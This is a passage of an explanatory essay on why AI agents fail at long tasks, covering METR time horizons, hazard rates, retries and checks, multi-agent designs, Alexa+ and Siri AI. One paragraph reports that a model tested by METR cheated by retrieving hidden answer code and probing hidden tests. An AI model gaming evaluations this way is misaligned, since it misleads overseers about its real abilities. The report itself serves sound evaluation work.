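Between the first and last rows, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, but the 80% horizon less than doubled. For these three models, the 50% horizon therefore overstates the gain for someone who needs the agent to succeed most of the time. METR has found very similar growth in the two horizons across its larger set of models, and three models are too few to outweigh that finding.

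In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, and its new estimates for 14 models were generally within the old estimates' margins of error (METR, 2026). It corrected a calculation mistake in March. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest task in the original set took people about 16 hours, so a horizon well beyond that depends heavily on extending the curve.

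Cheating makes the figures harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model retrieved hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. An automatic test would count such runs as successes, so the measured horizon depends heavily on how many of them METR detects and how it scores them. OpenAI also had to review and approve the published summary.

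METR released another update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly at work that a computer can check, such as coding, but did worse when the task called for judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

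*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly that horizons based on tidy benchmark tasks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real work. It cites internal OpenAI figures showing that the 80% horizon on research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart implied. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones.

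### Human time and the number of steps

Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can require very different numbers of steps from an agent. Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks which take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because the agent can read a long file in one call. Software tasks that take a person just as long needed 15 to 25 calls. An agent that gets 97% of its calls right would complete a six-call task 83% of the time and a 20-call task 54% of the time, even if both took a person an hour.

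The number of calls an agent makes isn't a good measure of a task's length, because an agent may click the same broken button fifty times during a short task. Wang and colleagues therefore count the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. In their example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

In a long task, such as debugging a complicated program, later steps depend on what earlier ones revealed. By contrast, METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could work on them separately.

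The time a task takes a human also predicts an agent's success better in some fields than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covered areas such as self-driving and computer use, left out benchmarks where human time hardly predicted success and a time horizon would therefore have meant very little.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the p^n model to human time. Suppose that, for every minute a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance:

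```
chance of success on a task of t minutes = 0.5^(t / T50)
```

T50, the 50% horizon, is the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. If T50 is one working day, the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent that can complete one day's work may fail to complete two in a row because the second day adds another chance to fail.

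The formula also predicts the 80% horizon, T80:

```
0.8 = 0.5^(T80 / T50)
T80 / T50 = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322
```

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction, given the uncertainty in the measurements. GPT-5's was 0.18, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.09, less than a third of the prediction. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, whereas a constant hazard rate with the same 50% horizon would put it at about an hour and a half.

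Ord has since abandoned the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data persuaded him that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, as Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explained in February 2026. The new curve, called a Weibull distribution, has a second parameter, k:

```
chance of success = exp(−(λt)^k)
T80 / T50 = 0.322^(1/k)
```

Here λ sets the overall rate of failure. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, rises if k is more than 1 and falls if k is less than 1. Every model in the reanalysis had a k below 1, usually around 0.6, which gives a ratio of 0.15. That is close to GPT-5's ratio but higher than Claude Opus 4.5's. A ratio as low as Claude Opus 4.5's would need a k of about 0.48, but its estimated k was similar to that of other models. Ord says he is puzzled by this and suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy.

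METR's data compare success on different tasks, so their falling hazard rate doesn't show that an agent gets more reliable as it works. As Ord pointed out in 2025, a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling rate even if the rate is constant within each task. The falling rate is therefore consistent with Mittal's finding, based on following agents through individual runs, that agents make more errors as a run goes on.

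Ord estimates that k is about 0.37 for people, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human data also combine people of different abilities, which would lower k in the same way as a mixture of tasks.

The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. If the 50% horizon is two hours, the 99% horizon is less than two minutes under a constant hazard rate and about six seconds under a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and predicts a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty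 ones could distort the result.

### Success on every attempt

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks, or that it succeeds half the time at each of them. METR found that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

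τ-bench, a benchmark from 2024 in which an agent deals with simulated customers, measures consistency with a score called pass^k. This is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. (The k here has nothing to do with the one in the Weibull curve.) It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which rises with more attempts, whereas pass^k falls.

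Khanal and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% in all eight attempts when each task was repeated (pass^8). If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

Lee's analysis of Toolathlon shows the same pattern in newer models, though it covers none from the second half of 2026. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed 38.6% of the tasks. Across 2,286 pairs of a model and a task, the model succeeded in all three attempts in 12.5% of pairs, failed all three in 65.0%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. The average success rate was about 24%, so if every pair had had the same chance of success, only about 1.3% would have had three successes.

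Pass^k is more useful than a single success rate for someone who wants an agent to do the same job every week. An agent that files an expense report correctly in one trial may have been lucky. If its real success rate on that report is 80%, it has a 51% chance of filing three in a row correctly and only a 17% chance of filing eight.

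## When does dividing the work make success more likely?

Dividing the dinner request into ten stages doesn't by itself reduce the work or the chance of a mistake. An agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. Division makes success more likely if the agent can catch a mistake at the end of a stage and redo only that stage, or if working on one stage at a time makes each stage easier.

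### Checks and retries

The table compares four ways of running the same ten stages. The last column counts repeated stages too.

| Arrangement | Calculation | All ten right | Average stages worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.9^10 | 35% | 10 |
| Perfect check after each stage, up to three tries | (1 − 0.1^3)^10 | 99% | 11.1 |
| Check after each stage that misses 30% of mistakes, unlimited tries | (0.9 / 0.93)^10 | 72% | 10.8 |
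| Perfect check at the very end, up to three tries at the whole task | 1 − (1 − 0.9^10)^3 | 72% | 20.8 |

Suppose a task has ten stages, the agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time, and a perfect check lets it try each stage up to three times. A stage then fails only if all three attempts fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so each stage succeeds 99.9% of the time and all ten succeed 99% of the time. The retries add little work, because the agent repeats only about one stage in ten.

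Most checks miss some mistakes. Suppose an agent gets a stage right on 90% of tries, and a check accepts every right result but also 30% of the wrong ones. Then 3% of tries produce a wrong result that passes, and 7% produce a wrong result that the check rejects. The harness repeats the rejected tries until something passes, so 96.8% of accepted results are right (0.90/0.93). The chance of getting all ten stages right is then 72%.

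This agent would also succeed about 72% of the time with only three tries per stage, so allowing more barely helps. Doing much better requires improving the check or the agent. With unlimited tries, every remaining failure is a mistake that passed the check, so the agent will report it as a success.

Even a perfect check is much less useful at the very end, because the agent has to redo all ten stages after one mistake. It would need up to 11 attempts at the whole task to reach a 99% chance of success. Prasad and colleagues criticise methods that retry a whole task, since the model may be struggling with only one sub-task.

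All these figures assume that retries fail independently, so a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. That is often untrue. If the user's messages contain a long conversation with the wrong Ana and one short note from the right one, the agent may find the wrong Ana every time. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from stages like this, where the agent always fails. Then at most 95% of stages can succeed, and the chance of getting all ten right is at most 60%, even with a perfect check and unlimited tries. The harness could still detect the failure and ask the user.

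Some stages are also much easier to check than others. A program can look in the restaurant's system for a table for five on Thursday, but it can't easily tell whether the agent found the right Ana.

### Does a fresh start help by itself?

Khanal and colleagues call decomposition the "highest-leverage" way to make agents more reliable. They propose dividing a long task into n short segments and restarting the agent at each boundary. If p_S is the model's success rate on short tasks, they say, its success rate on the long task should rise towards

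```
p_S^n / p_S^(n−1) = p_S
```

DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks and 79.8% of the longest, so the expected gain from dividing the work is 13.1 percentage points. For Qwen3 30B, the expected gain is 41.5 points.

The algebra is correct, but the result is the chance of completing one segment after all the others have succeeded. The chance of completing the whole chain is p_S^n, which is lower:

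| Model | Undivided | Claimed after division | Two segments | Four segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.8% | 92.9% | 86% | 74% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.3% | 75.8% | 57% | 33% |

By this calculation, dividing a task into four segments would already make success slightly less likely than leaving it whole. The longest tasks take a person at least two hours and the shortest at most five minutes, so a realistic division might need 24 segments, and DeepSeek V3 would then succeed about 17% of the time.

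The argument depends on restarting the agent and on the segments being independent, but it includes no check for failure. A restart clears the context, which may help a confused agent, but it doesn't repair the previous segment's work. If that segment ended with the wrong Ana, the next one starts with the same mistake.

With a perfect check added and up to three independent tries per segment, DeepSeek V3 would complete all 24 segments 99% of the time, which is better than the paper claims. Khanal and colleagues may therefore be right to recommend decomposition, though their derivation leaves out the check that would make it work. They also suggest that an agent whose behaviour has become disorganised should continue from its last verified checkpoint, but they leave testing this to future work.

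### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme test so far of dividing work. Its system, MAKER, solved a puzzle that takes more than a million moves, with a separate model call for every move.

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

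MAKER gives the model only the information it needs for the next move. The model returns a move and the new position of the disks, which the harness puts into the next prompt. The prompts don't include the history of the game, so the context doesn't grow as the game goes on.

The harness doesn't accept the first answer. It asks for the same move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single vote is right, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative (the worst case), then

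```
chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)
```

Suppose a model gets 99% of single moves right. Without voting, its first mistake would come after about 100 moves on average. The formula gives these results for the 20-disk puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of no mistakes in the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | almost 0 |
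| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the lead makes a wrong move 99 times less likely. Since nearly all the votes agree, a lead of four takes only slightly more than four calls per move on average. In the study, fairly small models without special training in reasoning were good enough.

Voting corrects errors only if the model doesn't keep making the same one. MAKER therefore also throws away any answer with a warning sign, such as the wrong format, and generates a new one. Meyerson and colleagues argue that a formatting error can be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too, so MAKER doesn't try to repair badly formatted answers the way many systems do to save money.

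Small steps make the voting practical. A model that gets 99% of moves right gets a block of 100 moves completely right only 37% of the time, and the harness would have to compare whole blocks to count the votes. With one move per call, the right answer is usually the most common one. The method needs this to be true at every step, because if the model gives a wrong answer most often, voting makes that answer more likely to be chosen.

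The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers could define a step in advance, but they say finding good steps automatically is still an open problem. The position of the disks contains all the information the next call needs. Two answers are easy to compare, and asking for a move several times changes nothing in the outside world.

The dinner request has few of these advantages. An agent could take several votes on a restaurant before booking, but two votes might give the same answer in different words, such as "somewhere quiet near the station" and the restaurant's name. If every call reads the message from the wrong Ana, the votes will all agree on a wrong answer.

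An ordinary computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, and say they chose the puzzle to test whether language models can carry out very long tasks. They reply to the objection that real work can survive a few mistakes by saying that some safety-critical work can't, and that researchers have to deal with rare errors when a test allows none.

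### Everyday requests

Everyday work has less obvious boundaries. OneDayAgent, which Zheng and colleagues tested on 104 everyday tasks, usually divided a task into two to four sub-tasks and left 16 of the tasks whole.

The researchers also ran the tasks with the division, the final check or both switched off:

| Version | Score | Minutes per task | Tool calls | Perfect scores | Zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
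| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 52 | 9 |
| Division only | 0.804 | 38.1 | 45.7 | 54 | 3 |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 | 29.3 | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 | 51.6 | 58 | 5 |

Division improved the score even without the final check. The earlier calculation assumed that the agent's success rate at each stage stayed the same, but dividing the work may make a stage easier by giving the agent a shorter goal and a context without old search results. If division raised the success rate per stage from 90% to 95%, the agent would complete all ten stages 60% of the time instead of 35%, even without checks.

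The final check improved the score as much as dividing the work did, and it added about two minutes per task instead of ten and a half. Adding division to a system that already had the check raised the score by less than two points and took 24 minutes longer. On 17 of the tasks, the version with only the final check beat the full system. With only 104 tasks, some of these differences could easily be due to chance, but the case for always dividing everyday requests seems fairly weak.

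In the full system, the final check sent nine tasks back for repair, and six of them recovered. One user asked for new text, a photograph and one slide fewer in a presentation about the language of flowers. The agent split this into research, which went well, and editing, which failed because of a file error. When the agent combined the results, it reported the failure, and the check found no presentation. The agent then made the missing file and passed a second check. A missing file is one of the easiest mistakes to detect, and the same check would have had more trouble with an error in the content, such as the wrong meaning for a lily.

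### Splitting too finely

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Harnesses for Inference-Time Alignment over Execution Trajectories*, tested how the number of sub-goals affects an agent's success. They gave the same agent workflows with one to ten sub-goals on Terminal-Bench v2, a set of hard tasks performed through a command line. The pass rate rose up to six sub-goals and then fell. Chen and colleagues cite this study in their survey and conclude that the right amount of division depends on how uncertain the task is.

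A simpler experiment suggests why the pass rate falls. A simulated agent had to reach a total of 100 by adding random amounts, and the harness divided the total into equal sub-goals. A sub-goal counted as complete when the agent came within two of it. Even if the agent completed every sub-goal, these errors could add up to as much as eight with four sub-goals of 25, and up to 50 with 25 sub-goals of four. An agent that usually adds about ten at a time would also have trouble stopping at four. The best number of sub-goals depended on the size of the agent's normal steps.

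A language model may have similar trouble if a workflow makes it stop at points that don't match how it works. A coding agent might naturally write a function and its test together. Making it submit the function first adds another point where it can fail, and the test may later show that the function was wrong.

Wang and colleagues also argue that a harness doesn't have to prescribe a task all the way to the end. Every prescribed stage shortens the work that remains for the agent to plan, but it's also one more stage that the agent has to get through. Suppose the agent gets through each prescribed stage 97% of the time, and each one improves its chance of finishing the rest by a smaller amount than the one before:

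| Prescribed stages | Gets through them | Finishes the rest | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 97% | 65% | 63% |
| 2 | 94% | 75% | 71% |
| 3 | 91% | 77% | 70% |
| 4 | 89% | 78% | 69% |

In this invented example, the developer should stop after two stages. A more capable agent would be more likely to finish alone, so the best stopping point would probably come earlier. The simulations showed this pattern.

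The evidence from a real agent comes from a single task, scheduling requests to a language model. The agent kept revising its intermediate decisions and never finished when it was given a detailed ten-step workflow. It succeeded when it was given only the first three steps (read the inputs, find the feasible sizes and choose the shared shapes) and planned the rest itself. This shows that a full workflow can hinder an agent, but one task isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

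Detailed instructions can also mislead the agent. In another experiment, a model analysed a chart, and its rate of made-up claims rose from 20% to nearly 90% as researchers added instructions that didn't fit the evidence in the chart. The rate stayed at about 35% when the added instructions did fit. The theory doesn't obviously explain why the rate started lower with the instructions that didn't fit.

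*From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to the same question because its system, AdaPlan-H, chooses how detailed a plan should be. The planner writes a rough plan and can then expand it into one or two more detailed versions. For comparison, the researchers trained planners that always wrote a fixed number of levels of detail. The table shows average scores out of 1 on ALFWorld, the game about household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments. "New" tasks differ from those used in training.

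| Levels in the plan | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.533 | 0.496 |
| Always two | 0.529 | 0.381 | 0.501 | 0.526 |
| Always three | 0.500 | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.560 |
| Chosen for each task | 0.543 | 0.590 | 0.588 | 0.553 |

Tan and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that too many levels can reduce performance. Going from two levels to three lowered the score in only one of the four columns of scores, by less than three points. On ScienceWorld, always writing three levels scored higher than choosing the number of levels for each task. The researchers also say that deeper plans might do even better, since they never tried more than three levels.

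These levels also describe the same job in more or less detail, rather than separate stages, and the agent reads them all together without stopping to submit anything in between. AdaPlan-H is therefore better evidence that a small model benefits from a detailed plan than that an agent can divide its work too finely. The Terminal-Bench result tests the second claim more directly, though it comes from one agent on one benchmark.

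### Orchestrators and sub-agents

An agent can also give its sub-tasks to other agents. This agent, the orchestrator, divides the goal into parts, then writes instructions and starts a sub-agent for each one. Each sub-agent has its own context window, runs its own loop of tool calls and returns a result. The orchestrator then combines the results or asks for more work. Researchers have given this design a lot of attention, and Chen and colleagues file 338 of the 1,547 papers in their survey under orchestration.

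For the dinner, an orchestrator could send five sub-agents to read the menus of five restaurants at once. Each might read twenty pages and return two sentences, so the orchestrator's context would stay short. The orchestrator would need to find out about Ana's allergy first, though, because its instructions to the sub-agents would have to specify what to look for.

Information can get lost between an orchestrator and a sub-agent in both directions. A sub-agent has only the information in its instructions and whatever its tools return. If the orchestrator writes "find a restaurant without peanuts" and leaves out the size of the group, the sub-agent may recommend a place with tables for two. When the sub-agent reports back, the orchestrator gets a conclusion without the evidence. A sub-agent might report "no peanuts on the menu" after reading that the kitchen fries in groundnut oil, and nothing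 in that report would indicate a problem. Chen and colleagues describe this kind of loss as the characteristic failure of systems that carry a task beyond one context window.

OneDayAgent has the same problem even though it runs its sub-tasks one after another, because each one passes on only a short answer. Later sub-tasks can also open files from earlier ones, which helps if the short answer left out a detail. The final check also uses the original request, which reduces the risk of losing a requirement when the agent writes the sub-tasks.

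### Anthropic's research system and Cognition's objection

Anthropic described a product built this way in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025). A lead agent plans the research and saves the plan outside its context window. It then starts several sub-agents, usually three to five, which search in parallel. The lead agent reads their findings and decides whether it needs more. After it writes the report, another agent matches the claims to their sources.

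The instructions for the sub-agents needed a lot of work. Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. When the lead agent gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Sub-agents can also save their work to files and return a reference, so the lead agent doesn't have to repeat it.

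A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents scored 90.2% higher, in relative terms, than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. It did especially well on questions with many separate parts, such as finding the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

The gain required many more tokens. Anthropic found that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The multi-agent system may therefore have performed better largely because it used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Separate context windows are still a practical way to use that many tokens, since one agent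 would eventually fill its context window.

In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against this design in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. His main point was that an agent's actions contain decisions nobody has written down. Suppose an orchestrator splits the work of building the game Flappy Bird between two sub-agents, assigning one the background with pipes and the other a bird the player can move. The first might build a background in the style of Super Mario, while the second builds a bird that doesn't match it or move correctly. Both have followed their instructions, but the orchestrator has to combine parts that don't fit.

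Giving both sub-agents the original request wouldn't solve this, because neither can see the other's decisions. Yan recommended a single agent that works through the parts in order, with the whole record in its context. For very long tasks, he suggested using a separate model to compress the record into its important details and decisions, though he warned that this is hard to get right.

Harrison Chase of LangChain replied a few days later in *How and when to build multi-agent systems* that the two companies agreed on more than the titles of their posts implied. Both thought the hardest part was giving each agent the right context. Chase also pointed out that reading is easier to divide than writing. Several agents can read at the same time without interfering with each other, but if they all write at once, their work can conflict. Anthropic's sub-agents gathered information in parallel,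 but one agent wrote the report. Anthropic had also said that most coding work has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does.

### Comparing one agent with several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) controls for token use by giving single-agent and multi-agent systems the same tools and similar token budgets. It compares a single agent with four multi-agent designs in 180 combinations of design, model and task, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

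On financial analysis, where agents can examine different parts of a question separately, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On PlanCraft, which involves planning how to make items in Minecraft, every multi-agent design did worse, by 39% to 70%. Each action in PlanCraft changes the materials available for the next one, so the agents spent part of their budget communicating about work that they couldn't really divide. On web browsing, the best design gained only about 9%. (All of these are relative changes.)

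The study also found that extra agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. If that holds for newer models, which complete more tasks by themselves, extra agents should help on fewer of the same tasks. The threshold comes from a statistical fit to four benchmarks, so it's a rough guide at best.

Checks mattered here too. The researchers estimated that errors grew to 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked independently and nobody compared their results along the way, but to 4.4 times with a central coordinator. If one sub-agent finds that Ana has a peanut allergy and another finds a dairy allergy, a coordinator can notice the difference and find out which Ana each of them meant.

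In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues read records of failed runs and sorted the problems into 14 types. Independent annotators agreed closely when applying these types (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then used a language model to label a collection that grew to more than 1,600 records from seven multi-agent systems.

Just over two-fifths of the failures came from the design of the system or its instructions, such as an agent that ignored its role, repeated finished steps or failed to stop when it should have. About a third came from the way agents worked together, such as when one withheld information or ignored another's answer. The rest, a little over a fifth, were failures of checking, such as when an agent ended the job too early or checked the result only superficially. For instance, a chess program could pass a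 check that it ran without errors and still allow illegal moves.

These shares come from older systems, several of which imitated a software company by giving agents roles such as programmer and tester. They show how common each type of failure was, not how much damage it did. If the final check is missing, any of the other failures may lead to a wrong result that the system reports as finished.

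## How much of the agent design have Alexa and Siri adopted?

Alexa+ and Siri AI both use a language model to interpret requests, and both can carry out several actions for one request. But developers wrote the code for most of those actions in advance, and the model chooses among them much as an agent chooses among its tools. The companies' examples are far shorter than the tasks that coding agents do. Most information about how the two systems work comes from Amazon and Apple, and their announcements give no success rates.

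### Alexa+

By July 2026, Amazon had opened Alexa+ to all customers in the United States and Canada, with early access in eight other countries. It is free for Amazon Prime members and costs $19.99 a month for everyone else.

Programs use interfaces called APIs to request services from each other. At the launch of Alexa+, Amazon said it had built an architecture that lets the models call the APIs of tens of thousands of services and devices, and make several calls in a row. In its example, Alexa+ books a user's lunch at a favourite restaurant and then texts a friend about it.

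Amazon organises these abilities into "experts", each a group of systems, APIs and instructions for one type of task, such as controlling a smart home or making reservations (Amazon, 2025). An expert resembles a domain in the older Alexa, but the older system sent each request to a single domain, whereas the lunch request needs both a reservation service and a messaging service.

Alexa+ also has to choose a model for each request. More capable models often take longer to answer, and people expect Alexa to be fast. Amazon says a routing system instantly matches each request with the best model from a range that includes its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. A request to dim the lights might go to a small, fast model, and a request to plan a weekend to a larger one. But a router has to estimate how hard a request is before any model has worked on it. It could plausibly underestimate "Move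 Thursday's dinner," which sounds like a simple calendar change.

Amazon says it has taught Alexa+ to use websites as a person would when a company has no API or its API lacks the action a customer wants. In Amazon's example, Alexa+ would find an oven repair service through the website Thumbtack, log in, arrange the visit and report back without supervision. This is the part of Alexa+ closest to an agent, because the model would have to work out which pages to open and what to do on each. However, Amazon's announcement, updated in July 2026, still describes the oven repair in the future tense, so the example is weak evidence of what customers can do now.

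### Siri AI

Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026 and released it as a beta in September, at first only for devices set to English. It runs on recent iPhones, iPads, Macs, Apple Watches and the Vision Pro headset, but not on the HomePod smart speaker, where the older App Shortcuts still work. In a house with both kinds of device, "Hey Siri" can therefore reach either the new design or the older one.

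The central component is the system orchestrator, which coordinates apps rather than giving work to sub-agents. It uses the Spotlight index, which makes the user's content searchable, and the App Toolbox, which presumably holds the actions that apps offer. Apple (2026) says both work entirely on the device. The language models run partly on the device and partly on Apple's servers. Apple calls them Apple Foundation Models, while Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models power the assistant.

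Siri AI can search the index by meaning as well as by exact words. A search for messages about movies can find one that mentions only a film's title, and a search for Ana's allergy might find "I can't eat peanuts". An app's content appears in the index only if its developer has added it.

Apps offer their actions to Siri AI through App Schemas. A schema is Apple's definition of one action or one type of content, including the information it needs. Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas*, a talk for developers, demonstrates one with a sample messaging app called UnicornChat. The user asks Siri to send a message to Glow, one of the app's characters, asking what movies Glow recommends. Siri AI then works through these steps:

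1. The language model interprets the sentence and selects the schema for sending a message.
2. Siri looks up "Glow" and finds the matching contact in the app.
3. Siri passes the contact and the text of the message to the app.
4. The app's own code sends the message and returns a record of it to Siri.

An Alexa developer from 2017 would recognise most of this, since the schema is an intent and the recipient and the text are its slots. But the language model can handle far more wordings than a list of example sentences can, fill a slot by searching the user's content, and carry content from one app to another. For "email my wife this reply from Bubbles", Siri has to identify the reply on the screen, work out who the user's wife is and give the text to a mail app. The apps can't call each other directly, so the orchestrator passes the text between them.

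### The model chooses and fixed code acts

Alexa+ divides the work in a similar way when it calls an API. The model infers that the user wants the kitchen light off, and existing code sends the command to the lamp.

With this division, a model can choose the wrong action or give it the wrong value, but it can't invent a new kind of action. Developers can also test the fixed part separately. Apple provides a framework that runs an app's actions without Siri, so a developer can check that the app sends a message correctly when it receives a contact and some text. Such a test can't show whether the model will choose that action, or the right contact, when a user speaks. Nobody can test every combination, either, once one request can involve several apps.

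This protection is mostly lost when the assistant navigates websites, because a browser, like a command line, is a general tool, and website buttons can do things that no developer at Amazon has reviewed.

### Why Apple chose fixed schemas

At the developer Q&A in June 2026, somebody suggested that it would be more flexible to let apps describe their abilities in ordinary text, as developers can for GPT and Claude, and asked why Apple hadn't done so. The engineers answered that Apple wanted consistency and privacy, and that schemas also have a security benefit.

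A user who has learned to send messages through Siri in one app can do it the same way in another. Apple supplies the sample phrases and trains the model on them, so developers don't have to. Apple can also extend the same schema to other languages.

The privacy argument seems weaker. The engineers explained that the system can use content an app adds to the index, but other apps can't unless the developer shares it. Apple could presumably apply the same rule to an app's free-form descriptions of its actions.

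The security benefit is easier to see. If Siri knows that an action sends money, it can ask the user to confirm before the money leaves. With a free description, the model would have to work out from the text that the action was risky. (Money is a slightly awkward example, because another developer in the same session pointed out that there was no schema for finance.)

Siri doesn't ask for confirmation before every action. According to another talk by Apple, it may change a private calendar event without asking, but ask before changing a lunch with other guests. Siri treats content as private by default, so if developers don't tell it which events are shared, it may change those without asking too. An answer on Apple's developer forum, *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, adds that the system decides when to run these checks by evaluating the risk of each request. Developers can also require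 the user to unlock the device first.

Apple enforces some of this before an app reaches users. In the UnicornChat demonstration, the engineer adds the schema for sending messages, and the build then fails in Apple's development software because the app also needs the schema for drafting messages. Siri may have to show the user a draft before sending it.

### Apps that fit no schema

One developer at the Q&A had a time-tracking app that didn't quite fit Apple's schemas for timers and calendar events. The engineers recommended adopting the parts that did fit, and suggested more general but less capable ways of connecting to Siri for the rest.

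An app can offer Siri its search page, for example. If the user says, "Order me a bicycle on my favourite marketplace app," Siri opens the app with the search results, and the user has to finish the order. The developer can also create an App Shortcut, but the user has to say a set phrase to run it, as they did before Siri AI.

Some developers found the rules confusing. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's forum, one developer quotes Apple's documentation as saying that Siri AI works "better" with actions that follow a known schema, which suggests that other actions might work too. Another had watched Apple's talks and concluded that an app has to use the published schemas. The engineers at the Q&A also said that integration with Siri AI requires a schema.

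The old SiriKit had a similar limit. Apple now has more schemas and a model that understands ordinary language, but the developer of a gardening app still can't get Siri AI to plan a flower bed just by describing how to do it. A general agent could use such a description immediately, but it would also have to decide for itself whether to ask the user before ordering 400 tulip bulbs.

### The dinner on both systems

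The companies' descriptions cover most of the separate steps of the dinner request:

| Step | Alexa+ | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what Ana can't eat | Possible if the user has told Alexa+ or shared the message with it | Possible by searching the user's messages |
| Find a restaurant | Can suggest one that suits diets it remembers | Can search the web |
| Book a table | Can book through OpenTable | Depends on whether the booking app fits a schema |
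| Update the calendar | Can add events | Can change an event, perhaps after asking for confirmation |
| Tell the guests | Can text a contact | Can send messages |

Alexa+ looks better equipped to book the table. Amazon says that Alexa+ can take into account, for example, that a user's daughter is vegetarian and their partner avoids gluten when it suggests a restaurant. But the user has to give it that information first. If Ana mentioned peanuts only in a private message last spring, Amazon's account gives no reason to expect Alexa+ to find it.

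Siri AI has the opposite strengths. Apple advertises that it can find a restaurant a friend recommended in a message, and finding Ana's allergy is much the same task. But if the booking app doesn't fit any schema, Siri may only be able to open the app's search page.

The table doesn't show that either assistant can do the whole job. The model would still have to work out these steps itself and change them if the best restaurant was full.

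Asking the user to confirm wouldn't necessarily catch a mix-up between two Anas either. If Siri finds several contacts with similar names, it may ask which one to message, but its search for the allergy could still return a note from a different Ana. Siri might then ask, "Move dinner to this restaurant?" and the user could agree without knowing that it was chosen because of someone else's dairy allergy.

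### Do they set their own sub-tasks?

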